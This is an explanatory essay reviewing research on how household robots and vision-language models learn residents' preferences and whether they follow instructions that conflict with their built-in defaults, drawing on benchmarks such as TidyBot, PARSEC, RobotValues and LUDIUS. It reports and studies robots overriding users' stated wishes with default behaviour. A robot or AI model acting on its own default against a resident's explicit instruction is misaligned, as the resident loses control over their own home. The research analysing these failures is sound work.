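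1. The system writes the examples as a short piece of computer code. The code lists the objects and the two receptacles, then gives one command per example, such as placing the mug on the desk. It ends with an unfinished comment that begins with the word "Summary".
2. An LLM completes the comment. A good completion would be "put things used for work on the desk and dinnerware in the cupboard".
3. The LLM extracts the categories from this rule, here "things used for work" and "dinnerware". They become the labels for the image classifier, CLIP.
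4. The robot drives to the nearest object on the floor and photographs it, and CLIP picks the label that best fits the photograph.
5. The LLM receives the rule and the label and names a receptacle. The robot puts the object there.

The robot repeats the last two steps until it has cleared everything off the floor, including the jigsaw.

The system doesn't use the examples again after the second step. Suppose the LLM had written "put stationery on the desk and tableware in the cupboard" instead. This fits three of the four examples and sounds reasonable, but CLIP would label the mug as tableware, and the robot would put it in the cupboard. This would be an override, because the mug was one of the resident's own examples.

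### What the examples added

TidyBot's developers tested the choice of receptacle on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles. For each receptacle, the LLM, a version of GPT-3, receives two example objects and has to place two new ones, for a total of 672 new objects.

| What the LLM used | Example objects placed correctly | New objects placed correctly |
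|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 45.0% | 45.6% |
| The examples, without a summary | not reported | 78.5% |
| Its own summary | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.1% | 97.5% |

The LLM's default, at 45.6%, was better than random guessing, but not by much. With 672 new objects, two per receptacle, there are 336 receptacles across the 96 scenarios, or an average of 3.5 per scenario. If every scenario had exactly 3.5, a random guess would be right 1 / 3.5 ≈ 29% of the time. The real figure is somewhat higher because the number of receptacles varies, but it can't exceed 35%, which is the result if half the scenarios had two receptacles and half had five.

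Some users also had rules that no default could have anticipated. *From Templates to Natural Language* (2025) reproduces one of the human-written summaries, which puts heavy items on the left shelf and light items on the right. General knowledge about homes doesn't favour either shelf. So the rise from 45.6% to 91.2% shows that examples taught the LLM a lot about each user, but the benchmark doesn't separate users who contradicted a default from those whose choices were arbitrary.

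A model with a better default did not necessarily learn better from the user's examples. PaLM, a Google LLM, placed 49.6% of the new objects correctly without any preferences, slightly more than the GPT-3 model, but reached only 75.7% with its own summaries.

The results for the example objects show more directly whether a default overrides the user's examples. The user had already told the system where these objects go, yet when the LLM used its own summaries, it put about one in twelve somewhere else. These errors need not all come from a default. Some summaries merged receptacles, such as "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers", and so no longer specified which one to use. Whatever the cause, an easy fix is for the robot to check whether an object is among the examples before it consults the rule.

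In a user study, 40 people affiliated with the researchers' institutions compared the LLM's placements with those of a simpler method, which puts each new object wherever the most similar example went. They preferred the LLM's placements 46.9% of the time and the simpler method's 19.1% of the time, and rated the two equal the rest of the time. The participants judged which placements better fitted somebody else's examples, so the study is good evidence that the LLM interpreted the examples much as people do, but it doesn't show that residents would be happy with the result.

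### Why a written rule may help

Adding a summary raised the LLM's accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points, even though the examples were the same. According to *TidyBot*, the wrong placements without a summary were generally sensible but might not match the user's preferences.

In one of its illustrations, a user keeps a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. With no information about this user, the LLM put new socks in the drawer and new shirts in the closet. When it had the examples but wrote no summary, it still put black and navy socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet. It sorted the new clothes by colour only after it had summarised the examples as "light-colored clothes" and "dark-colored clothes".

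Three of the four examples fit the usual way of sorting, with socks in the drawer and shirts in the closet. Only the yellow shirt shows that this user sorts by colour. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.9 for sorting by type and 0.1 for sorting by colour, and assumes that people break their own rule for one object in 20. The yellow shirt is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely to be in the drawer if the user sorts by colour, so

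P(colour | examples) = (0.1 × 19) / (0.1 × 19 + 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

If the model assumes that people break their rule for one object in ten, the ratio falls to 9 and the two rules are equally probable. A model with a slightly stronger default would dismiss the yellow shirt as a mistake. (These numbers are invented, and an LLM does not work through such a calculation.)

Writing a summary may help because the summary has to cover the yellow shirt along with everything else. An LLM that places black socks without first writing a summary can find an example with socks in it and stop there. The TidyBot paper gives a more general explanation, that LLMs do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering.

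The simpler method from the user study placed 83.7% of the new objects correctly, more than the LLM did with the same examples and no summary. It uses CLIP to measure how similar two object names are, with no built-in assumptions about where objects usually go. Its higher accuracy also suggests that the default was interfering with the LLM's use of the examples. This evidence is weak, however, because a version with a different similarity measure placed only 77.8% correctly.

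More recent experiments suggest that instructing a model to infer the user's preference improves its plans much more than having it also write the preference down. Xu and colleagues measured how many steps they had to add, delete or replace to turn a model's plan into the plan the user wanted. For preferences about storing and handling things, the right plan had about 16 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro received images from videos of the user's past behaviour, and its plans needed 8.7 changes when it planned directly. When prompted to infer the preference without writing it down, it produced plans that needed 4.6 changes. Writing the preference down reduced this to 4.3.

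Summaries may also have had an advantage partly because older LLMs were weaker. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) compared TidyBot's summaries with raw examples on four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It used three sets of household choices, each with one invented user's preferences.

| Test | No preferences | Raw examples | TidyBot's summary |
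|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 50.3% | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Putting objects away (from Housekeep) | 28.0% | 38.1% | 35.5% |
| Choosing which item to fetch | 30.8% | 27.4% | 31.0% |

Raw examples did better than summaries in the kitchen and when putting objects away, though the four models differed so much that the order could easily change with other models. The differences between tasks are more informative. Ten examples were enough to settle most of the kitchen requests but helped little with putting objects away, where the preferences cover many objects and receptacles. In the fetching test, the user had a strict ranking within each of ten categories, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. Eleven examples reveal very little about ten rankings, and neither method clearly improved on the default.

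### What a rule leaves out

TidyBot's summaries were least accurate in the 27 scenarios where the user sorted some things by an attribute, such as being plastic or metal. Using these summaries, TidyBot placed 85.6% of new objects correctly in those scenarios, compared with 91.0% where the user sorted by general category and 93.9% where the user sorted by function, such as winter and summer clothes. Many scenarios mix several kinds of rule, so these groups overlap. An object's name usually reveals its category but often not its material or weight. A real robot would have to judge these from a photograph, in which heavy and light boxes can look the same.

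Exceptions are another risk, because summaries leave out details. Some of TidyBot's scenarios contain exceptions, such as shirts that go on the sofa when all other clothes go in the closet, and the summaries worked nearly as well for these as for ordinary categories, at 90.1%. But the benchmark provides two examples and two new objects for every receptacle, so its exceptions tend to cover groups of objects, while the resident's mug is a single object. If six other cups go in the cupboard, "cups go in the cupboard" is a good summary of the seven examples but is wrong about the mug.

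A designer can't solve this just by telling the LLM to preserve every oddity. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that their method, ContextSortLM, was sensitive to stray placements, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. They plan to make it ignore such outliers. That would stop the robot from learning to put mugs in the fridge, but it could also lead it to ignore a mug on the desk. Repetition distinguishes the two, since a mug that is in the fridge in only one of five arrangements is probably there by accident, unlike one that is on the desk in all five. A method that learns from a single arrangement can't make this distinction unless the user says that the placement was deliberate.

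A rule can also fail because the user's reason has no convenient name. The forgetful person in Collin and Ayub's example might show the robot three placements: pills on the counter, an umbrella on the door handle and bills on the table. "Things I would otherwise forget" explains all three, but an LLM may well just list them. According to *TidyBot*, such lists were the most common fault in its summaries. A list gives no guidance about new objects, so when a library book appears, the robot uses its default. Even if the LLM found the right reason, CLIP would still have to recognise "things I would otherwise forget" in a photograph of a book.

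### The robot's 85%

TidyBot's developers also ran the whole system on a wheeled robot with an arm. They set up eight scenarios with ten objects each and ran every scenario three times, for 240 objects in total. The robot put 85.0% of them, or 204, in the right receptacle. The result breaks down as follows:

- *Finding the object*: an overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects, so the robot missed 18.
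- *Recognising it*: CLIP chose the right category for 95.5% of the objects the camera had located, which lost another 10.
- *Choosing the receptacle*: given CLIP's category, the LLM made the right choice every time.
- *Moving the object*: the robot carried out the movement successfully 96.2% of the time, which accounts for the remaining 8 or so.

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.925 × 0.955 × 1.00 × 0.962 ≈ 0.85. All the losses came from seeing and handling objects, so the 85.0% is almost no evidence of whether the robot would override a user. The perfect score for choosing receptacles is also less impressive than it sounds, because by that stage the LLM only has to look up a category in a rule it wrote, and eight scenarios provide few chances for the rule to be wrong.

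The trials do show a practical benefit of working from a rule. CLIP recognised 95.5% of the objects when its labels were the two to five categories from the summary, 70.7% when they were the names of all the objects in the scenario, and 52.3% when they were the names from all eight scenarios. But CLIP always picks one of its labels, so in the invented living room it would have to classify the jigsaw as either dinnerware or a thing used for work.

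### Tests with real people's arrangements

PARSEC, a benchmark by Ramachandruni and Chernova, is closer to how people behave than TidyBot's benchmark, whose users followed clear-cut rules. Each of PARSEC's 72 online workers arranged six sets of objects in the same piece of furniture. A method can learn from five of the arrangements and has to complete the sixth. The score is the share of objects it puts on the same surface as the worker did.

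| Method | Information about the user | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TidyBot variant | One earlier arrangement | 0.44 |
| APRICOT without its questions to the user | Five earlier arrangements and the objects already in place | 0.53 |
| ContextSortLM | Same as APRICOT | 0.59 |
| Small per-user model | Same as APRICOT | 0.59 |
| APOLLO (the small model with an LLM for close calls) | Same as APRICOT | 0.61 |

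The first three methods used GPT-4. The TidyBot variant received one randomly chosen arrangement, because its prompt has room for only one. APRICOT used all five arrangements to write a single description of the user's preferences. Ramachandruni and Chernova suggest that these descriptions were too general and led APRICOT to crowd similar objects together. APRICOT fell furthest behind ContextSortLM in furniture with several kinds of surface, scoring 0.56 to ContextSortLM's 0.65.

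Since earlier methods without an LLM had scored at most 0.37, they also concluded that pretrained common sense is important for adapting to new users. The per-user model that Collin and Ayub tested a year later casts doubt on this, since it matched ContextSortLM without any general knowledge of homes. Adding an LLM for the 23% of objects where the model's confidence was lowest raised the score by only 0.02. A robot that can learn from five arrangements of the same shelves may therefore not need a default for most objects. Nobody has rerun the comparison with a 2026 LLM, which might do better than GPT-4.

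It would be a mistake to read the fall from TidyBot's 91.2% to 0.44 as a sign that the method had stopped working. The variant used a newer LLM than the original, so the tests themselves probably account for most of the difference:

- In TidyBot's benchmark, as *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) points out, the scenes are small and each object has a single correct place. In PARSEC, the correct place is wherever the worker happened to put the object that time. If someone keeps the peanut butter on either of two shelves, a robot that chooses the other one gets no credit.
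- TidyBot's examples include two objects for every receptacle. One random arrangement of a fridge may leave some shelves empty.
- Much of the furniture in PARSEC has identical shelves, so a method can group the right things together and still lose points for choosing the wrong shelf. In sparsely filled furniture, all the methods that Ramachandruni and Chernova tested were better at grouping objects than at choosing the surface.

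PARSEC's scores therefore understate how acceptable the results would be. The 108 raters who examined some of the arrangements tolerated most departures from what the worker had done. They objected mainly when a robot put an irrelevant item in an easily reached or special-purpose place, such as the vegetable drawer. Even so, only 21% to 27% of them, depending on the type of furniture, judged that the TidyBot variant's arrangement perfectly matched the worker's preferences, compared with 38% to 61% for ContextSortLM.

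Neither team reported how an LLM would score on PARSEC without seeing any of the user's earlier arrangements. The results therefore show which methods learn most from a user's history, but not how much that history changed any method's output from the default.

### Inferring preferences from past behaviour

A few examples usually fit more than one preference. In *APRICOT*, Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) tested this with 100 invented cases about organising a fridge, each with two demonstrations by a simulated user. When an LLM summarised the demonstrations without asking questions, its summary was equivalent to the user's true preference in 35% of cases. It did well when the user always put the same category in the same place, and worse as the preferences became more complex. Their full system asks the user questions to resolve the ambiguity.

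Models can nevertheless learn some unusual habits from behaviour alone. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated homes, the user keeps fruit on the bed. In three demonstrations, the user put oranges, an apple, a banana and a strawberry there, and put other things, such as a DVD and a pen, elsewhere. GPT-4.1 then received a scene with a grape, a banana and a pencil. It put the fruit on the bed and left the pencil alone. Llama 3, a much smaller model, put all three on the bed. This is only one case, but no ordinary default would put fruit on a bed, so GPT-4.1 must have learned the habit from the demonstrations.

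Both of those models read a written record of what the user had done, but a home robot has to work from its camera, which is harder. When Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro images from videos, it identified 63% of the preferences about storing and handling things after three demonstrations, up from 32% with none. GPT-5.5 had reached 92% working from text. Gemini was also less accurate at applying what it had learned in another home. For preferences about the order of tasks, its accuracy was 68% when the new task was in the same room as the demonstrations and 52% when it was somewhere else.

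In all these tests, the model chose from a list of possible preferences, which a real robot wouldn't have. The researchers also selected the relevant demonstrations for it, whereas a robot that has spent months in a home would first have to find them in its own records. *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (2026) reports that simulated household robots often failed to use earlier interactions to find the right object. For example, a user might ask for shoes for a particular occasion in a house with several pairs, where only the user's history can show which pair they mean.

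Even when a model finds the right memory, it may not act on it. Models usually follow a relevant preference when it is supplied with the task. TidyBot's LLM placed 97.5% of new objects correctly with human-written rules, and Gemini's plans for storing and handling things were almost perfect once Xu and colleagues supplied the true preference. But *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested chat assistants on applying what they remembered from earlier conversations, and even the best acted appropriately on at most two-thirds of the preferences they could correctly recall. In one example, an assistant stored a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email, then didn't account for it when recommending a Thai dish.

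If household robots have the same weakness, a resident can't find out where a robot will put the mug by asking it where the mug belongs. The robot might correctly answer "on the desk" and still put the mug in the cupboard.

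## Instructions that conflict with the model's default

A robot that learns from a few examples can miss a preference because the examples fit more than one rule. An explicit instruction removes most of that ambiguity. If the resident of the invented living room asks the robot to leave the jigsaw alone and the robot boxes it up anyway, either it misunderstood the request or it followed its default despite understanding. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) comes closest to testing this on VLMs. It covers values such as privacy and safety rather than where objects go, but it compares a model's choices with and without a prompt that specifies what to put first.

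### Free choice and choice under an instruction

In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. There is no single correct response, because a robot that put safety first would mop the floor, while one that put her feelings first would try to comfort her.

The benchmark, RobotValues, contains 8,707 scenes like this. Each has a computer-generated photograph from the robot's viewpoint, a short description of what the robot is doing, and an average of about seven possible actions. LLMs wrote the scenes from profiles of survey respondents in 64 countries. The LLMs also simulated how the people affected would react to each action, and inferred from these reactions which value the action served. Another LLM sorted the values into ten household norms, such as safety, privacy, efficiency and honesty. Automatic filters and a manual review of the images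 removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenes.

Han and colleagues gave ten open VLMs used in robotics two tasks:

- *Free choice*: the model picks the action it considers most appropriate. It answers five times, with the actions in a different order each time, and its usual choice counts as its default.
- *Choice under an instruction*: the prompt tells the model to prioritise one value, such as privacy. Any action that carries this label counts as correct.

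They summarise the free choices by giving each value i a weight wᵢ, so that the probability of choosing an action that serves value i over one that serves value j is

P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1, for example, the model would choose safety three times in four. By default, most of the models favoured safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) and seldom chose actions that protected privacy or sensitive information. If these models ran household robots, residents with different priorities would have to keep correcting the robot, whichever model it used.

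### Why a score near chance matters

| Case | Models' accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction matched the default | 65.3–79.7% | about 35% |
| No clear default | 26.0–36.0% | not reported |
| Instruction conflicted with the default | 13.4–24.6% | about 20% |

Random choice does better in the first row because the values the models choose by default are also common ones. Safety alone accounts for 27% of all actions, so a scene often has more than one right answer when the prompt specifies safety.

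A drop in score between the first row and the last would not show much by itself. Suppose a model followed the instruction 60% of the time and otherwise followed its default. It would score 100% when the instruction matched the default and 60% when they conflicted. That is a drop of 40 percentage points, even though the model would follow the user's instruction in most conflicts.

The low score when instructions conflict with the default is the stronger evidence. Six of the ten models did worse than random choice, and the best beat it by only about 4 percentage points. A user whose wishes differed from the default would have done about as well with a robot that received no instruction and chose at random.

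This doesn't mean that the models were choosing at random. If they had been, they would have scored about 35% when the instruction matched the default, not 65% or more. A model that ignored the instruction completely and always repeated its default would score zero under conflict, because the default action is never a right answer there. The results lie somewhere between these extremes, and a rough calculation shows where. Suppose a model follows the instruction in a share f of cases, repeats its default in a share d, and picks at random in the remaining share r. Then

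accuracy when matched = f + d + 0.35r,

accuracy under conflict = f + 0.20r.

Qwen3-VL-2B scored 77.8% and 18.5%, which gives f ≈ 0.12, d ≈ 0.54 and r ≈ 0.34. Across all ten models, f is between 0.05 and 0.18, and d is between 0.41 and 0.56. On this estimate, the models repeated their default several times as often as they followed the instruction. Real models' behavior doesn't fit exactly into these three categories, and Han and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers were the default action, which would show whether the estimate is right.

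### Whether the models recognised the right action

The models might have failed because they couldn't identify which action served which value. A model can't put privacy first if it doesn't recognise that closing a door protects someone's privacy. In the terms used earlier, that would be a misunderstanding rather than an override.

To check this, Han and colleagues showed the models single actions and asked which value each action served most directly. The models followed conflicting instructions more often when they answered this question correctly, so poor recognition explains some of the failures. But even then, their accuracy under conflict was only 15.9% to 29.3%.

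This weakens the rival explanation but does not rule it out, because naming the value behind one action is easier than comparing seven actions to find the one that serves privacy best. The labels are also debatable, since each action gets only one norm and some norms overlap. For example, "consider human feelings" and "accommodate human behavior" are separate norms. A model that chose a considerate action when the prompt asked for accommodation would be marked wrong, even though a real user might be happy with it.

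More specific instructions helped a little. When the prompt named a detailed value, such as protecting an item labelled for someone with an allergy, accuracy under conflict was between 15.9% and 31.2%. If each detailed value fits only one of about seven actions, random choice would be right about 15% of the time, so most of the models were clearly above chance. A resident is more likely to say "leave the jigsaw on the floor" than "prioritise accommodation", so the main results may exaggerate how often such models would override an ordinary request. Still, even the most accurate model failed in more than two-thirds of conflicts, which is too often to trust it with such a request.

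### What fine-tuning changed

Han and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-2B further on 70% of the scenes, with the requested value in the prompt and a matching action as the answer. Its accuracy under conflict rose from 18.0% to 77.8%, almost the same as its overall accuracy of 78.0%, so a conflict with the default hardly mattered any more.

This rules out one pessimistic explanation of the first results, that a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) is too small to follow an instruction that conflicts with its default. Evidently, its earlier training had just not taught it to.

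It is less clear whether the failure is fixed. Nobody tested whether the fine-tuned model would leave a jigsaw alone when asked. The test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes and used the same ten norms, so the model may partly have learned how the generator labels actions. The improvement carried over only modestly to other tests. When the model had to choose the written reply that best expressed a requested value, its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.5%. On questionnaire items, an instruction to prioritise a value moved its ratings in the expected direction slightly more than before fine-tuning.

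Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. After further training on unlabelled demonstrations, Hong and colleagues' robot followed grasping commands no better than chance. The two results are consistent, because training teaches a model to use instructions only when its data pair different instructions with different actions.

Training a model to follow instructions that conflict with its default could also make it too obedient. RobotValues counts the requested action as correct whichever value it reflects, and its filters had already removed actions that ignored major safety problems. A model trained this way gets no practice at recognising unsafe requests, such as the one to keep bleach beside the juice.

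### Larger models

The models in RobotValues are small, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues left out closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini because they wanted models relevant to robotics, and they could not fully test Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 because of its cost and rate limits. But large general-purpose models now run robots too. GPT Astra, for example, ran the humanoid that cleared up a kitchen.

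The nearest equivalent for such models is *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which a VLM controls a simulated household robot by issuing commands such as "pick up" and "hand over". One set of episodes follows a Korean family celebrating the Lunar New Year, and the robot receives the household's rules in writing. To check that the models were following these rules and not their prior knowledge of the holiday, the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for instance by requiring the robot to serve children before elders.

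Seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, took a reversal test. In 57 cases a model passed an episode under the original rule, and in 56 of those it also passed under the reversed rule.

Size may not fully explain the sharp contrast with RobotValues. "Serve the children first" specifies an action, while "prioritise privacy" leaves the model to work out which action that means. The count also covers only episodes the model could already pass. Kim and colleagues don't report what the models did without a rule, so it isn't known how strong a default the reversed rules had to overcome. As they point out, varying one family's customs doesn't show that the result holds for other households.

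Larger models seem able to follow instructions to prioritize an abstract value, at least in text. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs written dilemmas that set one value against another, then ranked ten values by how strongly each model's answers expressed them. Without an instruction, GPT-5.2 put pleasure last and power second to last. The researchers then told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle, using each of the ten values in turn. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 cases.

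That instruction was much more forceful than most people's requests to a robot. Writing an answer in praise of pleasure is also easier than picking the one action out of seven that serves it. Some defaults also persisted under other kinds of pressure. When Zhang and colleagues invited ten models to criticise each value, all ten still defended independence and concern for all people on balance. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, all ten gave security a higher priority. A robot that has to act quickly might likewise prioritise safety, though nobody has tested this on robots.

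*NormGym* (2026) suggests that large models still have trouble completing a task while working out and following a norm that nobody has told them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task and followed the norm in 44.0% of cases. When the researchers told it the norm, this rose to 90.7%, slightly above the best human performance they observed. The model therefore rarely had trouble following a stated norm, so a resident who can say what they want should probably do so.

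LUDIUS also includes failures that would look like overrides to the resident but have other causes. In one episode, a woman wants something filling before an exam. A household rule forbids seaweed soup before exams, and the grandmother has just said that everyone may now share the food from the ceremony. The open model Kimi K3 correctly avoided the soup but still withheld the ceremonial food, because it followed an older rule about that food instead of the newer permission, not because of common sense. In other cases, the preference may never have reached the model. GPT-4o and most of the open models looked up their stored memories in about a third of episodes or fewer, while the other frontier models did so in about two-thirds or more.

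### Robots that follow the scene and neglect the sentence

Even if a VLM chooses the right action, a VLA may have to carry it out, and it can lose the instruction at that stage. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA on simulated tabletop tasks in the usual way, then trained another on the same data with the instructions hidden. On 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the first succeeded 47.8% of the time and the second 44.6%. They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of tasks:

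| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three LIBERO sets, each scene has only one task, so the robot can work out what to do from the picture alone. In LIBERO Goal, the same scene has several possible tasks. A bowl might need to go in the drawer or on the stove, and the robot nearly always failed without the instruction.

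This comparison shows that a robot could ignore its instructions and still perform almost as well, so training puts little pressure on it to use them. It doesn't prove that the first VLA ignored its instructions, because the second never had any. Fang and colleagues took normally trained VLAs and removed the instructions only at test time. On LIBERO, π0.5 still succeeded 51.7% of the time, down from 96.9%, and OpenVLA-OFT 69.1%, down from 97.1%. An earlier model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, so VLAs differ a great deal in how much they depend on the instructions.

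Lian and colleagues explain the problem with a limit from information theory. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share once the scene is known, and the right side measures how much uncertainty about the instruction remains at that point. Suppose 99% of the training demonstrations in one kitchen put the mug in the cupboard and 1% put it on the desk. The uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so the robot can learn almost nothing about how its actions should depend on what people say. With four equally common tasks in the same kitchen, the limit would be 2 bits.

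The obvious remedy is to record several tasks in every scene, but demonstrations are expensive. Lian and colleagues instead change what training rewards. Their method adds a term

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v),

which is large when the action makes it easier to guess the instruction than the scene alone does. A robot that always goes to the cupboard earns nothing from this term, because its movements don't reveal what anyone asked for. The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on four tasks in a simulator that looked different from the training scenes.

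Fang and colleagues leave the trained VLA as it is and correct its movements at run time. They compute one movement with the instruction and one without, then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without).

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm right, towards the cupboard, with no instruction, and 4 cm right when the resident says "desk". With ω = 2, the result is 10 + 2 × (4 − 10) = −2, so the arm moves 2 cm left, towards the desk. In tests where the instruction asked for something other than the scene's usual task, the better version of this method raised π0.5's success rate at the requested task from 13.2% to 21.7%. The robot still carried out the usual task in 36.2% of runs, down from 60.9%.

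Newer VLAs can do better without such corrections. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) asked their robot to reverse a familiar chore by putting dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the bin for dishes. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although all their demonstrations went from fridge to microwave. The new model did far better than its predecessors on both tasks. It has only about 5 billion parameters, so a large model isn't necessary. The researchers attribute the improvement to training on much more detailed prompts, which describe how to do a task as well as what to do.

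### Learned shortcuts and common sense

A VLA that goes to the cupboard because its demonstrators always went there is also following a default, but this default is a shortcut learned from the robot's own training. It is tied to the scene, so the robot would put the mug in the bath if the demonstrators had always done so. A commonsense default, such as the assumption that mugs are usually kept in kitchens, comes from text and pictures of many homes. Because it is tied to the object, it would send a mug to the cupboard even in a kitchen the model had never seen.

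Shortcuts also tend to fail when the scene changes. Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without instructions on varied recordings of real robots, and it almost never succeeded when tested in a simulator that looked quite different. This suggests that we could tell a shortcut from a commonsense default by putting the mug in an unfamiliar kitchen and giving the robot no instruction. A robot with a commonsense default should still head for a cupboard, whereas one with only a shortcut will probably do nothing useful.

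A model can also learn a shortcut tied to a particular word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested GR00T-N1.6 on layouts that recombined familiar positions and colours. The model followed every instruction about position but only 5% of those about colour, where guessing would have scored 50%. It had learned to move down whenever an instruction included the word "red", wherever the red object was.

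Common sense learned from the internet can even help a robot avoid a shortcut learned from its demonstrations. For the trip from the microwave to the fridge, the demonstrations conflicted with the instruction, and π0.7 needed pictures of what the scene should look like next to follow it. A separate image model, trained on web images and video, generated these pictures from the instruction.

The two kinds of default can also be in different parts of the same robot. A VLM planner might follow the resident's instruction and write "mug, desk", but the VLA might still take the mug to the cupboard by default. The written plan would look correct, so a tester who ran the reversal test only on the plan would miss the override.

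## Unusual scenes read as usual ones

A default can take effect even before the robot makes a plan, when the VLM turns the camera image into a description of the room. Suppose a resident keeps their slippers on top of the shoe cabinet, but the VLM reports them underneath, where most people's slippers would be. The robot then cannot learn the habit from the room, because its record puts the slippers in the usual place. TidyBot's classifier also mislabelled objects, but this kind of error always makes the home look more usual than it is.

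The numbers from the mug example show how much this matters. Slippers that live on top of the cabinet are there on 80% of days, and slippers that live underneath are on top on 20%. Each report of "on top" then multiplies the odds of the unusual habit by four, and each report of "underneath" divides them by four. A robot that trusts its VLM moves towards the right answer only if it gets "on top" on more than half of the days. If the VLM reads usual placements perfectly and unusual ones correctly with probability a, this requires

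0.8a > 0.5, or a > 0.625.

Below that, watching for longer makes the robot more certain of the wrong habit. (A robot that knew how often its VLM made this mistake could allow for it, and would still learn, but more slowly.)

No study here measures this for household habits. The closest experiments ask factual questions with one right answer about recoloured objects, animals with extra legs and strange scenes. They can show whether a VLM reads an odd arrangement correctly, but not whether a robot would work out that somebody wants it that way.

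### Answers that follow the picture

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured pictures of everyday objects that have a well-known colour, for example making a strawberry blue while keeping its texture and shading. They asked three open VLMs, each with about 7 billion parameters, either what colour "this" strawberry is or what colour "most" strawberries are. With the recoloured pictures, all three models answered over 80% of the "this" questions correctly. When they were wrong, they mostly gave a similar colour, such as gold for orange, rather than the object's usual colour. On the "most" questions they scored only 38% to 47%, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

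*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 469 of these recoloured images and five open models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. The models were right at least 86% of the time when asked what colour the strawberry is "here". When asked what colour a strawberry "usually" is, they were right only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, compared with over 90% when the picture showed the normal colour. This is the opposite of the slipper mistake. A robot with this weakness would read the resident's room correctly but might take one odd room as evidence about rooms in general.

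Whole scenes can have the same effect. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) paired strange pictures with unfinished sentences whose usual ending doesn't match the picture. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, both models they tested favoured "moon". Adding the pictures made the models less likely to prefer the usual ending, but across more than 430 such pairs, LLaVA-NeXT still preferred it in 27% of cases and Gemma 3 in 24%.

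### Answers that follow what is usual

Other experiments found that models often make the slipper mistake. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, including flags and chessboards. They gave birds a third leg and added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, got every question right on unaltered pictures and 17% right on altered ones. About 76% of their answers on the altered pictures, or roughly nine in ten of their errors, would have been right for the unaltered picture. For birds with an extra leg, accuracy was 1%.

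In one test, Vo and colleagues used the picture itself to create the expectation. They drew grids in which the number of shapes in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. For that cell, the models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern. A shelf with one deliberately different item might cause the same error, although nobody has tested that.

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses rare scenes that could really happen, such as a square watermelon. This avoids the problem that a model might reasonably discount a picture of something close to impossible, such as a three-legged bird. In one scene, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most mainstream models answered 114. The test has 4,500 pictures, each with four possible answers, and covers 24 models.

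Ma and colleagues also allowed for different models having different defaults. They asked each model the question without the picture, recorded its guess, and then counted how often it kept a wrong guess once it had the picture. GPT-5.5 did so 26% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%, and the open models between 30% and 72%. The paper's accuracy figures imply that 87% to 90% of the three closed models' errors matched the model's own guess. If the errors had fallen evenly on the three wrong options, 33% would have matched.

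Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, tested models with 4,698 question-and-answer items about generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat in a bathroom or a burning ice cube. Their main score depends on a model's weakest answer among six questions about a picture. GPT-4.1, the best of eight older models, scored 60% on these pictures and 86% on ordinary ones. People scored 96%. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers were the ones common sense would suggest. Some errors had another cause, because most models favoured certain positions in the list of answers and avoided the last.

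The models still averaged more than 95% on common-sense questions written for ordinary scenes when random noise replaced the pictures. A robot tested only in conventional rooms could therefore do well on such questions without using its camera.

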